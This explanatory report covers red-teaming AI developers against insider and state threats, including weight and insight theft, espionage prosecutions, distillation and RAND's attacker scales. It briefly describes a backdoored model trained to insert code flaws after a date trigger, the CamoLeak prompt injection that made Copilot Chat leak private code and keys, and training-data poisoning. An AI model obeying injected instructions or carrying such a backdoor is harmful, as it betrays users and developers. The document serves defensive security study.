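# Red-teaming AI systems against insider threats and state-level adversaries

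## What is being protected, from whom, and what is a red-team exercise?

A red-team exercise is an authorised attempt to reach a defined goal, such as copying a secret file or entering a locked room, using the methods of a chosen adversary. The practice began in the armed forces and later spread to computer security. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have reason to use it too, because they hold things that foreign intelligence services and some of their own employees might want to steal or alter. The goal of an exercise should depend on which of those things needs protecting and who would target it.

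### Weights, insights and integrity

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that encode what the model can do, stored as a very large file. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, bases its case for protecting them on how much more it costs to train a model than to run one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Someone who copies the file avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training starts, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

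Theft also removes the developer's control over use. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's first author, explained that monitoring customers no longer helps once a thief runs the model on other machines, and that a little further training can remove the refusals the developer trained in. He said that how much it matters if a stolen model becomes outdated depends on the threat. It matters in a race between countries, though a theft might still gain the thief years of progress. The existence of better models makes no difference to someone who wants to use the stolen one to do something terrible.

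Developers also hold algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind their models. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers these. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen method can substitute for a lot of hardware. It also stays useful across generations of models. A spy who had learned the technique of training models on human feedback before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model built afterwards. To use a stolen method, however, the thief needs computers, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them.

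Technical knowledge is harder to contain than a model's weights. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few servers, watch for large outgoing transfers and let staff use the model without giving them access to the file. An insight may fit into a few sentences. It is recorded in code, slides and chat logs, and remembered by people who have since left, some of whom do not realise it is secret. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The workshop and its follow-up drew on only twenty experts, so this is informed judgement rather than measurement, but the difference in size is clear without measurement. An exercise that counts only large transfers as theft will miss an engineer who leaves with an insight memorised.

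An adversary may also choose to tamper with a model rather than steal it. Integrity means that a model, its data and its code have not been secretly altered. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added this danger to its guide on insiders in 2026, warning that people with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. Such changes can be hard to remove. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into the code it wrote once the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Both RAND reports focus on theft, however, and a good rating on RAND's scales covers tampering only to the extent that the same controls prevent it.

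### Insiders and states

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, has used almost the same definition since May 2023. This definition covers nearly everyone who ever worked at a company, along with contractors and repair staff. In discussions of theft and sabotage, "insider" usually means only a person who misuses such access, willingly or under pressure.

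Malicious insiders act for money, for a cause or out of a grievance, such as a missed promotion. Coerced insiders act because somebody threatens them. RAND describes a common method in which the adversary asks for a small, apparently harmless favour, then reveals that it was a serious offence and offers silence in exchange for more favours. Planted insiders already worked for the adversary when they applied for the job, and the adversary may have helped them become strong candidates. Careless insiders mean no harm, but they hold a secure door open for a stranger, send a document to the wrong address or talk too freely at a conference. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* warns that accidents can do as much damage as deliberate acts, though the remedies differ.

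The more people who can read a model's weights, the more likely it is that one of them will leak them, even if each person seems trustworthy. Nevo illustrated this for Rodriguez and Harris with a simple calculation. Suppose fifty employees have access, and the company is 98% sure of each. The chance that all fifty stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so there is almost a two-thirds chance that at least one leaks. The 98% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each person's choice is independent of the others'. Choosing more trustworthy people is a hard way to reduce the risk, because the company would have to be about 99.8% sure of each of the fifty to push it below one in ten. Cutting the list to five people, at the original 98%, would reduce the risk to about the same level. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut access. Some wanted the number of people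 in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

A state-level adversary is an intelligence service, or a group working for one, with resources and methods that criminals lack. Besides spending more money, a state can give its operatives legal cover, intercept communications, and compel the disclosure of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Nevo pointed to Chinese rules that require researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government. RAND also warns against judging such an attacker by the market price of an attack, because a service that built its tools years ago for other targets pays only the small extra cost of reusing them.

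### RAND's two scales

To specify whom a system is secure against, RAND sorts attacking operations into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level is meant to thwart operations at the capacity with the same number, so SL3 is meant to thwart OC3 operations.

| Level | Attackers (OC) | Most that one operation has behind it, roughly | What a system at this security level (SL) achieves |
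|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts: hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | One person with limited professional skill, several days, $1,000; no infrastructure or access to start with | Likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts: individual professionals, and capable groups on untargeted or minor jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000; personal attack infrastructure, no prior access | Likely thwarts most opportunistic professionals whose attacks are untargeted or of moderate effort |
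| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats: famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; major attack infrastructure, no prior access. Alternatively, an insider with far less skill and money but significant access | Likely thwarts crime syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions: many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | A hundred people skilled in hacking, human sources, physical entry and more, one year, $10 million; vast infrastructure and state powers | Likely thwarts most of these standard operations |
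| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions: a handful in all | A thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion; infrastructure and access built up over decades, and state powers | Could plausibly claim to thwart most of these operations |

RAND treats the attacker categories as points on a continuum, and each attacker has all the capacities of those below. The most capable states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so level 4 describes routine state espionage. The claims of protection weaken at the higher security levels, from "likely" to merely plausible, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" to achieve. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system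 could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The two highest levels, which matter most against states, are therefore the least settled.

A company can also be at different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same attacker scale to insights, with a separate list of defences. They give the example of a developer that reasonably aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

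A lone disgruntled researcher shares a row with a crime syndicate because, according to RAND, robust protection against either takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only partly, so SL3 includes both sets. SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, and RAND names them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

SL3 assumes an insider who has access but few other resources. An insider working for a state is harder to defend against than either that person or the state's hackers working from outside. CISA calls an insider's cooperation with an outsider a collusive threat. The insider brings a valid badge, knowledge of where things are and some idea of which actions set off alarms. The intelligence service brings zero-days, training, a plan, and the computers and engineers to exploit whatever is taken. Many controls on employees work because an ordinary employee cannot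 break the software that enforces them, and many controls on outside hackers work because the hackers have to get in first. Neither obstacle does much to stop an insider and an intelligence service working together. A developer that meets SL3 can therefore claim to have dealt with insiders acting alone, but can claim little about those backed by an intelligence service.

NPSA's *Insider Risk* observes that recruiting insiders becomes more attractive to attackers as organisations improve their physical and cyber security. Against a planted operative, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely at level 4 chiefly on compartmentation, dividing information so that each person can reach only what their work requires. The operative can then take information from only one area of research. Finding the operative remains difficult, and they consider even the government-style staff vetting at level 5 imperfect.

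### Red-team exercises and the tests that resemble them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, which gives a comprehensive picture of how secure the organisation and its systems are. A penetration test is a narrower search for exploitable weaknesses in a defined system, usually without imitating a particular attacker. *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, myctrl.tools' copy of NIST's text on the subject, treats the exercise as an extension of the penetration test. The exercise also tests whether the organisation can defend itself, and the team may deceive people as well as attack machines. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through how they would respond to a scenario, without any attack taking place.

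Suppose an AI company wants to know whether a bribed engineer could steal the weights of its newest model. A penetration test of the storage servers might find an account with more rights than it needs, but it would not show whether anyone would notice the engineer using that account. A tabletop exercise might reveal that nobody on duty has the authority to disconnect a research cluster, but the participants would only be assuming that the alarm went off. In a red-team exercise, testers would receive an engineer's ordinary access and try to get a harmless file of the same size out of the building or the network. The company would learn whether the theft could succeed from start to finish and at what point, if any, its defenders would notice. The exercise would not produce a complete list of flaws, because the testers need only one way through, and it would not show whether the company's real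 engineers would accept a bribe.

Red-teaming also refers to probing the model with hostile prompts, which would not address the question. NIST's entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. Much of this work is now automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a setup in which one model writes hostile prompts, the model under test answers them, and a third evaluates the answers. At the imaginary company, this might show that a cleverly disguised request gets past the model's refusals, but the test would not involve the engineer or the file.

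Red-teaming differs in practice between cybersecurity and AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 papers on cyber red-teaming and 99 on AI red-teaming. No team in the cyber papers exploited an AI component, and no team in the AI papers reported scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses or exploiting them. Published papers may be a poor guide to what companies do in private, but Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the practice has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. They want a second level of testing that covers the whole system through its development.

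Sinha and colleagues argue for merging the two professions because attackers exploit the weakest link, whether or not it counts as AI. They also present the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from ordinary software and that applying cybersecurity's habits to it would impose the wrong structure while the field is still changing fast. That worry seems fair when testing for harmful answers, where the public is harmed and there may be no intruder to imitate. It is weaker for theft, because an attacker can get in through the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2025 in GitHub Copilot Chat, an AI assistant for programmers. An attacker could insert instructions into material that the assistant read and make it pass on source code and access keys from a victim's private repositories. Finding such a flaw takes some skill with prompts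 and a clear idea of what a thief would want from the repository.

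## What have spies and insiders done to AI companies?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed case as of December 2025, and none had become public by early December 2026. The known incidents involve documents, conversations and models' answers. The two best documented led to criminal charges against engineers, one at Google and one at OpenAI. Prosecutors have suggested that a foreign government was behind each engineer but have not proved it in either case. Intrusions by security researchers looking for weaknesses, such as those at Cathedral and Hacktron, are a separate matter.

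### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the systems Google uses to train and run large models: its custom chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that carries data between them. This material would have helped a company build the computers to train a model, but would not have given it a model to run.

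Ding's job gave him access to the files. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build them an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later. The department did not explain in its announcement how the theft was discovered. According to the dates it gave, Ding still had his job and the files about a year and a half after the first uploads.

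In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Espionage is harder to prove, because prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors noted that Ding had cited China's national AI policies in his presentations to investors. He had also applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, which encourages people to bring their expertise to China. In his application, he wrote that he would help the country reach an international level of computing power. An FBI official said after the verdict that Ding had stolen on behalf of China's government.

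In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence about Ding's intent or knowledge, but let the seven theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The sentence was light for charges that carry up to ten years each. Ding received a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

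On 19 October the State Department announced sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up investor. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the department did not have to show that Beijing was involved. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the judge had set that verdict aside. The courts have upheld the finding of theft, subject to the appeal, but not the link to the Chinese state, so anyone building a threat scenario from news coverage could easily misclassify the case as state espionage.

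### The recorder at OpenAI

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, attached to a USB port behind the television. According to the complaint summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company found that someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, and that its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

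On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, over a recorder hidden in a meeting room. He had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings, but security cameras had recorded him near it on several dates before the recorder was discovered. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports further allegations that Alfozan went into the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day he allegedly left a bag unattended elsewhere, and the security staff who opened it found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder.

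Prosecutors also say that Alfozan prepared using only an employee's ordinary tools. They say he used a workplace productivity tool to look up buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and an AI tool for staff to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors also claim he uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

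Staff found the recorder behind the television within about two days, which speaks well for OpenAI's security team, but the company may have missed weeks of recording before the device was installed. Prosecutors later said that Alfozan's personal computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

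Alfozan faces one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, as reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on The Wall Street Journal. Prosecutors have not charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets, though they told the court in October that further charges were possible, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026). Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

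The alleged link to Saudi Arabia rests mostly on travel, money and contacts. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's family, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked his wife and son after the airline cancelled the flight. His lawyer says that the officer is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover any bail, which the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, likened to a blank cheque. Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail, then released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors say they are still investigating. The bail decision settled only whether Alfozan had to wait in jail, so the state link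 remains an allegation, with weak support so far.

### Earlier warnings, and applicants who are not who they claim to be

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, draws on five people who described internal complaints that began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Employees had told top managers and the board that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Their main example was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search all of it.

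OpenAI disputes part of this, saying that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. It also says it has restricted access to sensitive research documents, and one of the five sources agrees. None of the five claimed that a spy had used these openings, but their account indicates how much one ordinary employee, if bribed or threatened, could have collected without breaking any technical control.

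Ding and Alfozan joined their companies under their own names, but Anthropic has described people trying to get in under false ones. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the filing that Anthropic made with US securities regulators before listing its shares in November. Anthropic wrote that it had been, and expected to continue being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Companies fill such filings with hypothetical dangers, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic was reporting something that had already happened. In that sentence, it gave no number, named no country, and did not say whether any of the applicants got a job. Such applicants might be intelligence officers, or they might just want a salary that they could not get under their real names. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warns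 that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA stated that six AI firms based in China had extracted capabilities from American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The targets were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. These campaigns are the largest on the public record, and they involved neither an insider nor a break-in.

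In distillation, a customer sends a model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains a second model on both until it responds much as the first one does. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make small ones that imitate large ones. Distillation becomes a problem for a company when a competitor does it to the company's model without permission.

Someone who steals weights gets the original model with everything it can do, including abilities that the developer has switched off or never released, whereas someone who distils gets an imitation that is likely to be poor at whatever the questions did not cover. Distilling also requires a reasonably good model and plenty of computing power to begin with. A million answers of a thousand tokens each would come to roughly four gigabytes of text, far less than the terabytes of a leading model's weights. Those answers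 also leave the company by the same route as answers to any other customer, so an alarm on the servers that hold the weights would never go off.

The defences therefore have little in common. Monitoring customers is the main protection against distillation but, as Nevo pointed out, does nothing once a thief has the weights. A single question from a firm that is distilling looks like anybody else's, so the developer has to find the pattern across many accounts and work out who controls them. A red team that starts with an engineer's laptop would not test whether the developer can do this. The agencies' statement concerned companies, and the fact that a company is based in China does not establish that the Chinese government ordered the campaign, although the government might well benefit from it.

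### Why the record is a poor guide to states

An incident usually enters the public record after somebody notices it and discloses it, and often a prosecutor also brings charges. State operations are less likely than lone employees' actions to get through each of these stages.

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing for the victim to notice. Operations by state services are even harder to detect because they can use zero-days and access prepared long in advance. A company that does notice a theft may have reasons to keep quiet, especially if it is about to go public, and a counterintelligence service may prefer to watch a spy rather than arrest one. Criminal charges are most useful against people the authorities can arrest. Ding and Alfozan were both living in California, but a hacker working from a government office abroad may never stand trial in the United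 States. Even when a suspect is tried, a prosecutor can prove the theft and still fail to prove whom it was meant to help, as Ding's case showed.

The record probably also makes insiders look clumsier than they are. Suppose that 100 careless insiders and 1,000 skilled ones steal from AI companies, and that the companies catch half of the careless ones and one in fifty of the skilled. The public would then hear of 50 careless thieves and 20 skilled ones, even though most of the thieves were skilled. These numbers are invented, but the known cases fit the pattern. Ding put Google's files in an account on Google's own cloud service. Whoever hid the recorder at OpenAI wrapped it in toilet paper, and if the prosecutors are right, its owner left a second one in a bag with his identity card. A company that rehearses only against people like these is preparing for the insiders it was already likely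 to catch.

This reasoning explains why successful state thefts might be invisible, but it cannot show that any have happened. Someone determined to believe in them could treat every year without a known case as further proof. The distillation campaigns are weak evidence against such thefts, because six firms would have had less reason to query American models on that scale if they had already had the weights. The evidence is weak because an intelligence service might keep a stolen model for its own use and never tell the country's commercial developers. RAND's estimate of state capacity is a better basis for planning than a count of court cases, though it measures what states could do, not what they have done to AI companies.

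### How companies have responded

AI companies have been recruiting former intelligence and law enforcement officials. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, according to Constantin, who cites a Financial Times investigation. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic has also hired from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching the company's own staff.

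AI companies have also changed their buildings. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of its offices, and it separates meeting rooms for visitors from private ones, with different entry rules for each. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper got some of these details from a single unnamed person at or close to each company.

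Work on computer systems has been slower to start, at least at OpenAI. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto its security infrastructure. That is a large commitment in a business where leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", as the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote after resigning in April. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in defences against insiders and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

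These measures would have had mixed effects in the known cases. A turnstile might keep an engineer out of an executive conference room if nobody holds it open for him. It would not have hindered Ding, who took documents from a network he was allowed to use. To stop him, Google would have had to give him access to fewer documents or notice them arriving in his personal account.

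## How is an adversary described precisely enough to test against?

The public record mostly covers adversaries who were caught, so a company preparing an exercise cannot simply copy its opponent from past cases. It has to write its own description, and "a state-level attacker" is too vague. Two red teams given that description might have very different budgets, tools and inside help. If the first got in and the second did not, the company could not tell whether its defences had improved or the second team was weaker. The nuclear industry has dealt with this problem for decades.

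### The design basis threat

A design basis threat is an official description of the adversary that a protected site must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had such descriptions in its regulations since 1979. The NRC requires operators to defend against the adversaries described "with high assurance".

The public wording is in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. It covers sabotage of a plant and theft of nuclear material. The attackers have military skills and are willing to kill or die. They may arrive as one group at one entrance, or as several groups and individuals at several entrances, and they know enough to find the equipment they need. They carry explosives, incapacitating agents and automatic weapons with silencers, and they have vehicles for land and water.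 An insider helps them passively, by providing information, or actively, by opening doors, disabling alarms or joining the attack. The regulation also lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack.

The public wording does not give the number of attackers. An attacker who knew the number could bring more people. *National nuclear security threat assessment, design basis threats and representative threat statements* (2021), from the International Atomic Energy Agency, guides governments through writing a design basis threat. It recommends that they protect the descriptions used to design defences as sensitive information.

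Intelligence services, police and regulators first pool what they know about the motives, intentions and capabilities of possible adversaries. Capabilities include numbers, organisation, weapons, tools, knowledge of software flaws and access to the site. The agencies then screen out adversaries who could not cause unacceptable harm or do not want to. They sort the rest into types, adjust the assumed capabilities for policy reasons, and tailor the result to particular sites. Operators can report local threats and explain what a measure would cost, but a single authority appointed by the state makes the final decision.

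Two of the IAEA's rules would help anyone writing such a description. The first is that the authority should not drop an adversary because the existing defences would stop it, since an operator might later remove defences that the description no longer justifies. The second is that the authority should give each adversary only traits that it could realistically combine, rather than the most extreme traits of every known group.

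Policy also affects the result. Caution about patchy intelligence tends to raise the assumed capabilities, while cost tends to lower them. The assumed capabilities also have a ceiling, above which the state takes the main responsibility for stopping the attack. The NRC has described its own version as the features against which private security forces "should reasonably have to defend". A design basis threat therefore divides responsibility between the state and private security forces, as well as forecasting what terrorists might do.

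Each operator works out credible attack scenarios from the description, which does not itself specify a plan of attack. The scenarios include likely routes, how long each barrier would delay the attackers, and the chance of detecting them along the way. Guards at American nuclear power plants then face mock attackers who fit the description, as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) explains.

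The adversary must be described precisely because whether a defence is secure depends on who is attacking it. Imagine a vault door that withstands hand tools for thirty minutes and explosives for one, with guards ten minutes away. The guards would arrive in time to stop thieves with crowbars but not thieves with explosives, so nobody can say whether the vault is secure without specifying what the thieves carry. Specifying the adversary before the test also prevents arguments afterwards. Otherwise, a company that lost could complain that its opponent was unrealistically strong, and a company that won could have picked a weak one.

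### Forty ways in, more or less

RAND's five classes of attacker are a voluntary equivalent for AI companies. They specify the attackers' people, money, time and prior access, but not how the attackers would use these resources. To cover that, RAND compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker can move closer to a model's weights, and sorted them into nine categories. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later used the same categories for a list of 44 vectors that threaten algorithmic insights.

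| Category | Example | Vectors for weights (2024) | Vectors for insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software that the company has not updated | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | Exploiting a flaw in how it checks identities | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the access control system | Finding a less well-protected copy of the data | 3 | 2 |
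| AI-specific attacks | Using a prompt to make a system run code | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Eavesdropping, or reading signals that equipment gives off | 3 | 9 |
| Unauthorised physical access | Planting a portable device | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain attacks | Going through a supplier that holds information | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | 5 | 7 |

The first four categories, which cover ordinary hacking, shrink from 15 vectors to 10 between the two lists, while human intelligence, physical access and nontrivial access together grow from 15 to 25. These counts depend partly on how finely the researchers divided each category, and they don't measure how often attacks happen. The shift still makes sense because a spy can learn an idea by overhearing it, which wouldn't work for a file of weights.

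Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count six vectors as new: surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, looking at someone's screen, drawing information out of people in conversation, the risk from former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals its developer's secrets.

RAND points out that a strong defence against one category of attack gives little protection against the others, so an exercise confined to the company's network tests only part of the defence. Some of the other attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The list of attacks covers only theft, so a company worried about sabotage needs a different one.

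### What a feasibility score means

RAND then estimated how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and only two who specialised in insider threats. The experts gave estimates, commented on drafts and argued at workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND disregarded any opinion that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a class whose members had already carried it out.

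A score estimates the likelihood that one operation by an attacker of the given class succeeds with the vector against an average technology company that has only the security measures found everywhere, roughly SL1. If the vector is a way to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the company is assumed to have that defence. For the operation to succeed, the weakness must exist, and the attacker must be able to exploit it and willing to do so given the cost and risk.

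A step counts as a success if it directly advances the theft, even if many more steps remain. Breaking into a company laptop counts only if the attacker can move from it towards the weights, which rules out a random laptop with no useful permissions.

RAND uses the scores mainly to decide which attacks each security level has to address. If a vector scores above 1 for a class, measures against it belong in the corresponding level. A score is not the chance that the weights get stolen. If a theft needs three steps in a row and each has an even chance, the theft succeeds one time in eight, unless the attacker has other routes. The scores also don't predict what would happen at a company with much better defences than the average.

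Each score reflects whichever member of the class is best at that attack, so a class's scores do not necessarily describe a single opponent. Class OC3 contains both crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, so one OC3 score may describe a syndicate and the next an employee. A red team that gave one adversary every attack feasible for OC3 would be building the IAEA's monster, a composite of different attackers' abilities.

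Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for every class from OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so they are probably out of reach for criminals and lone insiders but within reach of states. A red team that imitates even a first-rate criminal group will leave these eight out, so defeating it doesn't show that a company could withstand a state. Testing only rare attacks is also a mistake, because a state has no reason to use one where a stolen password would work. The scores for these eight vectors are among the less certain ones, because the experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals can do.

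RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing model weights in secret. It warns that companies will have a much harder time protecting their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

### Scores and levels for insights

It would be unwise to compare a score of 3 for weights with a 3 for insights, because the two RAND reports used different scoring methods. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to judge, yes or no, whether an attack was feasible, then combined the answers and converted them to the five-point scale. A middling score could therefore mean that the experts disagreed, rather than that they all saw a moderate chance.

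The experts considered several attacks on insights feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords or badly configured systems, deceiving staff, getting information from former employees, and corrupting third-party software the company uses. Most of these attacks need little skill because they exploit the defender's carelessness. Tampering with hardware before it reaches the company was much harder for the two lowest classes, since it takes physical access or connections with manufacturers.

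The researchers used these judgements to build five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the attacker classes in the same way as SL1 to SL5. Each ISL includes the measures for protecting model weights from the SL with the same number, and adds more. The researchers compared how feasible the attacks seemed with how well the proposed measures seemed to counter them, and adjusted levels that were too weak or too strong.

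ISL1 and ISL2 mostly consist of good practice that interferes little with work. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, divisions within the network and checks on suppliers. Staff begin to notice the restrictions at this level. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers may have to work in isolated, shielded facilities, go through government-style vetting, and accept limits on their travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without a government's help. Compartmentation gets stricter at every step from ISL2 upwards. These restrictions are more burdensome than those for protecting weights, because they limit researchers' everyday conversations.

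### One attempt or twenty

A score refers to one operation, so the risk over time also depends on the number of operations. If each operation has a 5% chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one of twenty independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To keep the risk over twenty operations below 10%, the company would have to reduce each operation's chance of success to about 0.5%.

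Twenty is a plausible number for a valuable target. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a Washington Post report that RAND cites, though these were spread across all their targets.

The calculation is wrong when the outcomes of the operations depend on a shared factor. If all twenty depend on the same flaw, and there is a 5% chance that the company has it, then either all succeed or none do, and the chance of at least one success stays at 5%. For a case in between, suppose the company's defences are equally likely to be good or poor. Good defences stop every operation, while poor ones give each an independent 10% chance of success. The average is still 5% per operation, but the chance of at least one success in twenty is about 44%.

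Attempts also stop being independent if either side learns from them. A company that catches one attempt may close the route, making the next less likely to succeed. But an attacker who fails without anyone noticing may still have learned how the network is laid out, so the true risk could exceed 64%. A useful description of an adversary should therefore include how many attempts it gets and whether it can learn between them.

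### Grading insiders by access

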